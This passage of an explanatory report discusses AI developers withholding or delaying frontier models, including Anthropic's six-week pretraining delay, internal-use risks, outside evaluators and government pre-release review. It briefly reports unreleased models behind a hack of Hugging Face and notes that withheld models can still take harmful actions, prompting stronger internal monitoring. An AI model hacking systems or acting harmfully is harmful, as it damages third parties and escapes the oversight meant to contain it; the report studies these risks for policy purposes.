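Anthropic separately delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's parameters and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the company's shares jumped on the news, although one day's share price is weak evidence of what a long pause would cost.

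A model that the public can't use may still be dangerous inside the company. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and reports the spokesperson's view that the company's responsibility starts in training. Mills also reports that unreleased models were behind the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Withholding a model protects against misuse by outsiders, but it doesn't stop employees from misusing it or the model from taking harmful actions. Anthropic limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

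Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, or even whether to train new ones. An internal model can still benefit the world. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. But if companies never release their best models, they alone decide which problems those models work on.

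A developer can also share a withheld model with a few outsiders. Anthropic gives some independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, so that people without a stake in a launch can look for dangers. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) describes a voluntary American program that lets the government examine a powerful model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners.

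Withholding a model works only until someone else releases a similar one. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that open-weight models tended to be only six to twelve months behind closed ones. Under the break-even rule, the share of the harm that returns by other routes rises as competitors catch up, while the public still goes without the withheld model. Anthropic's pause is therefore most valuable in its first months, and the company has to use that time to improve its classifiers.
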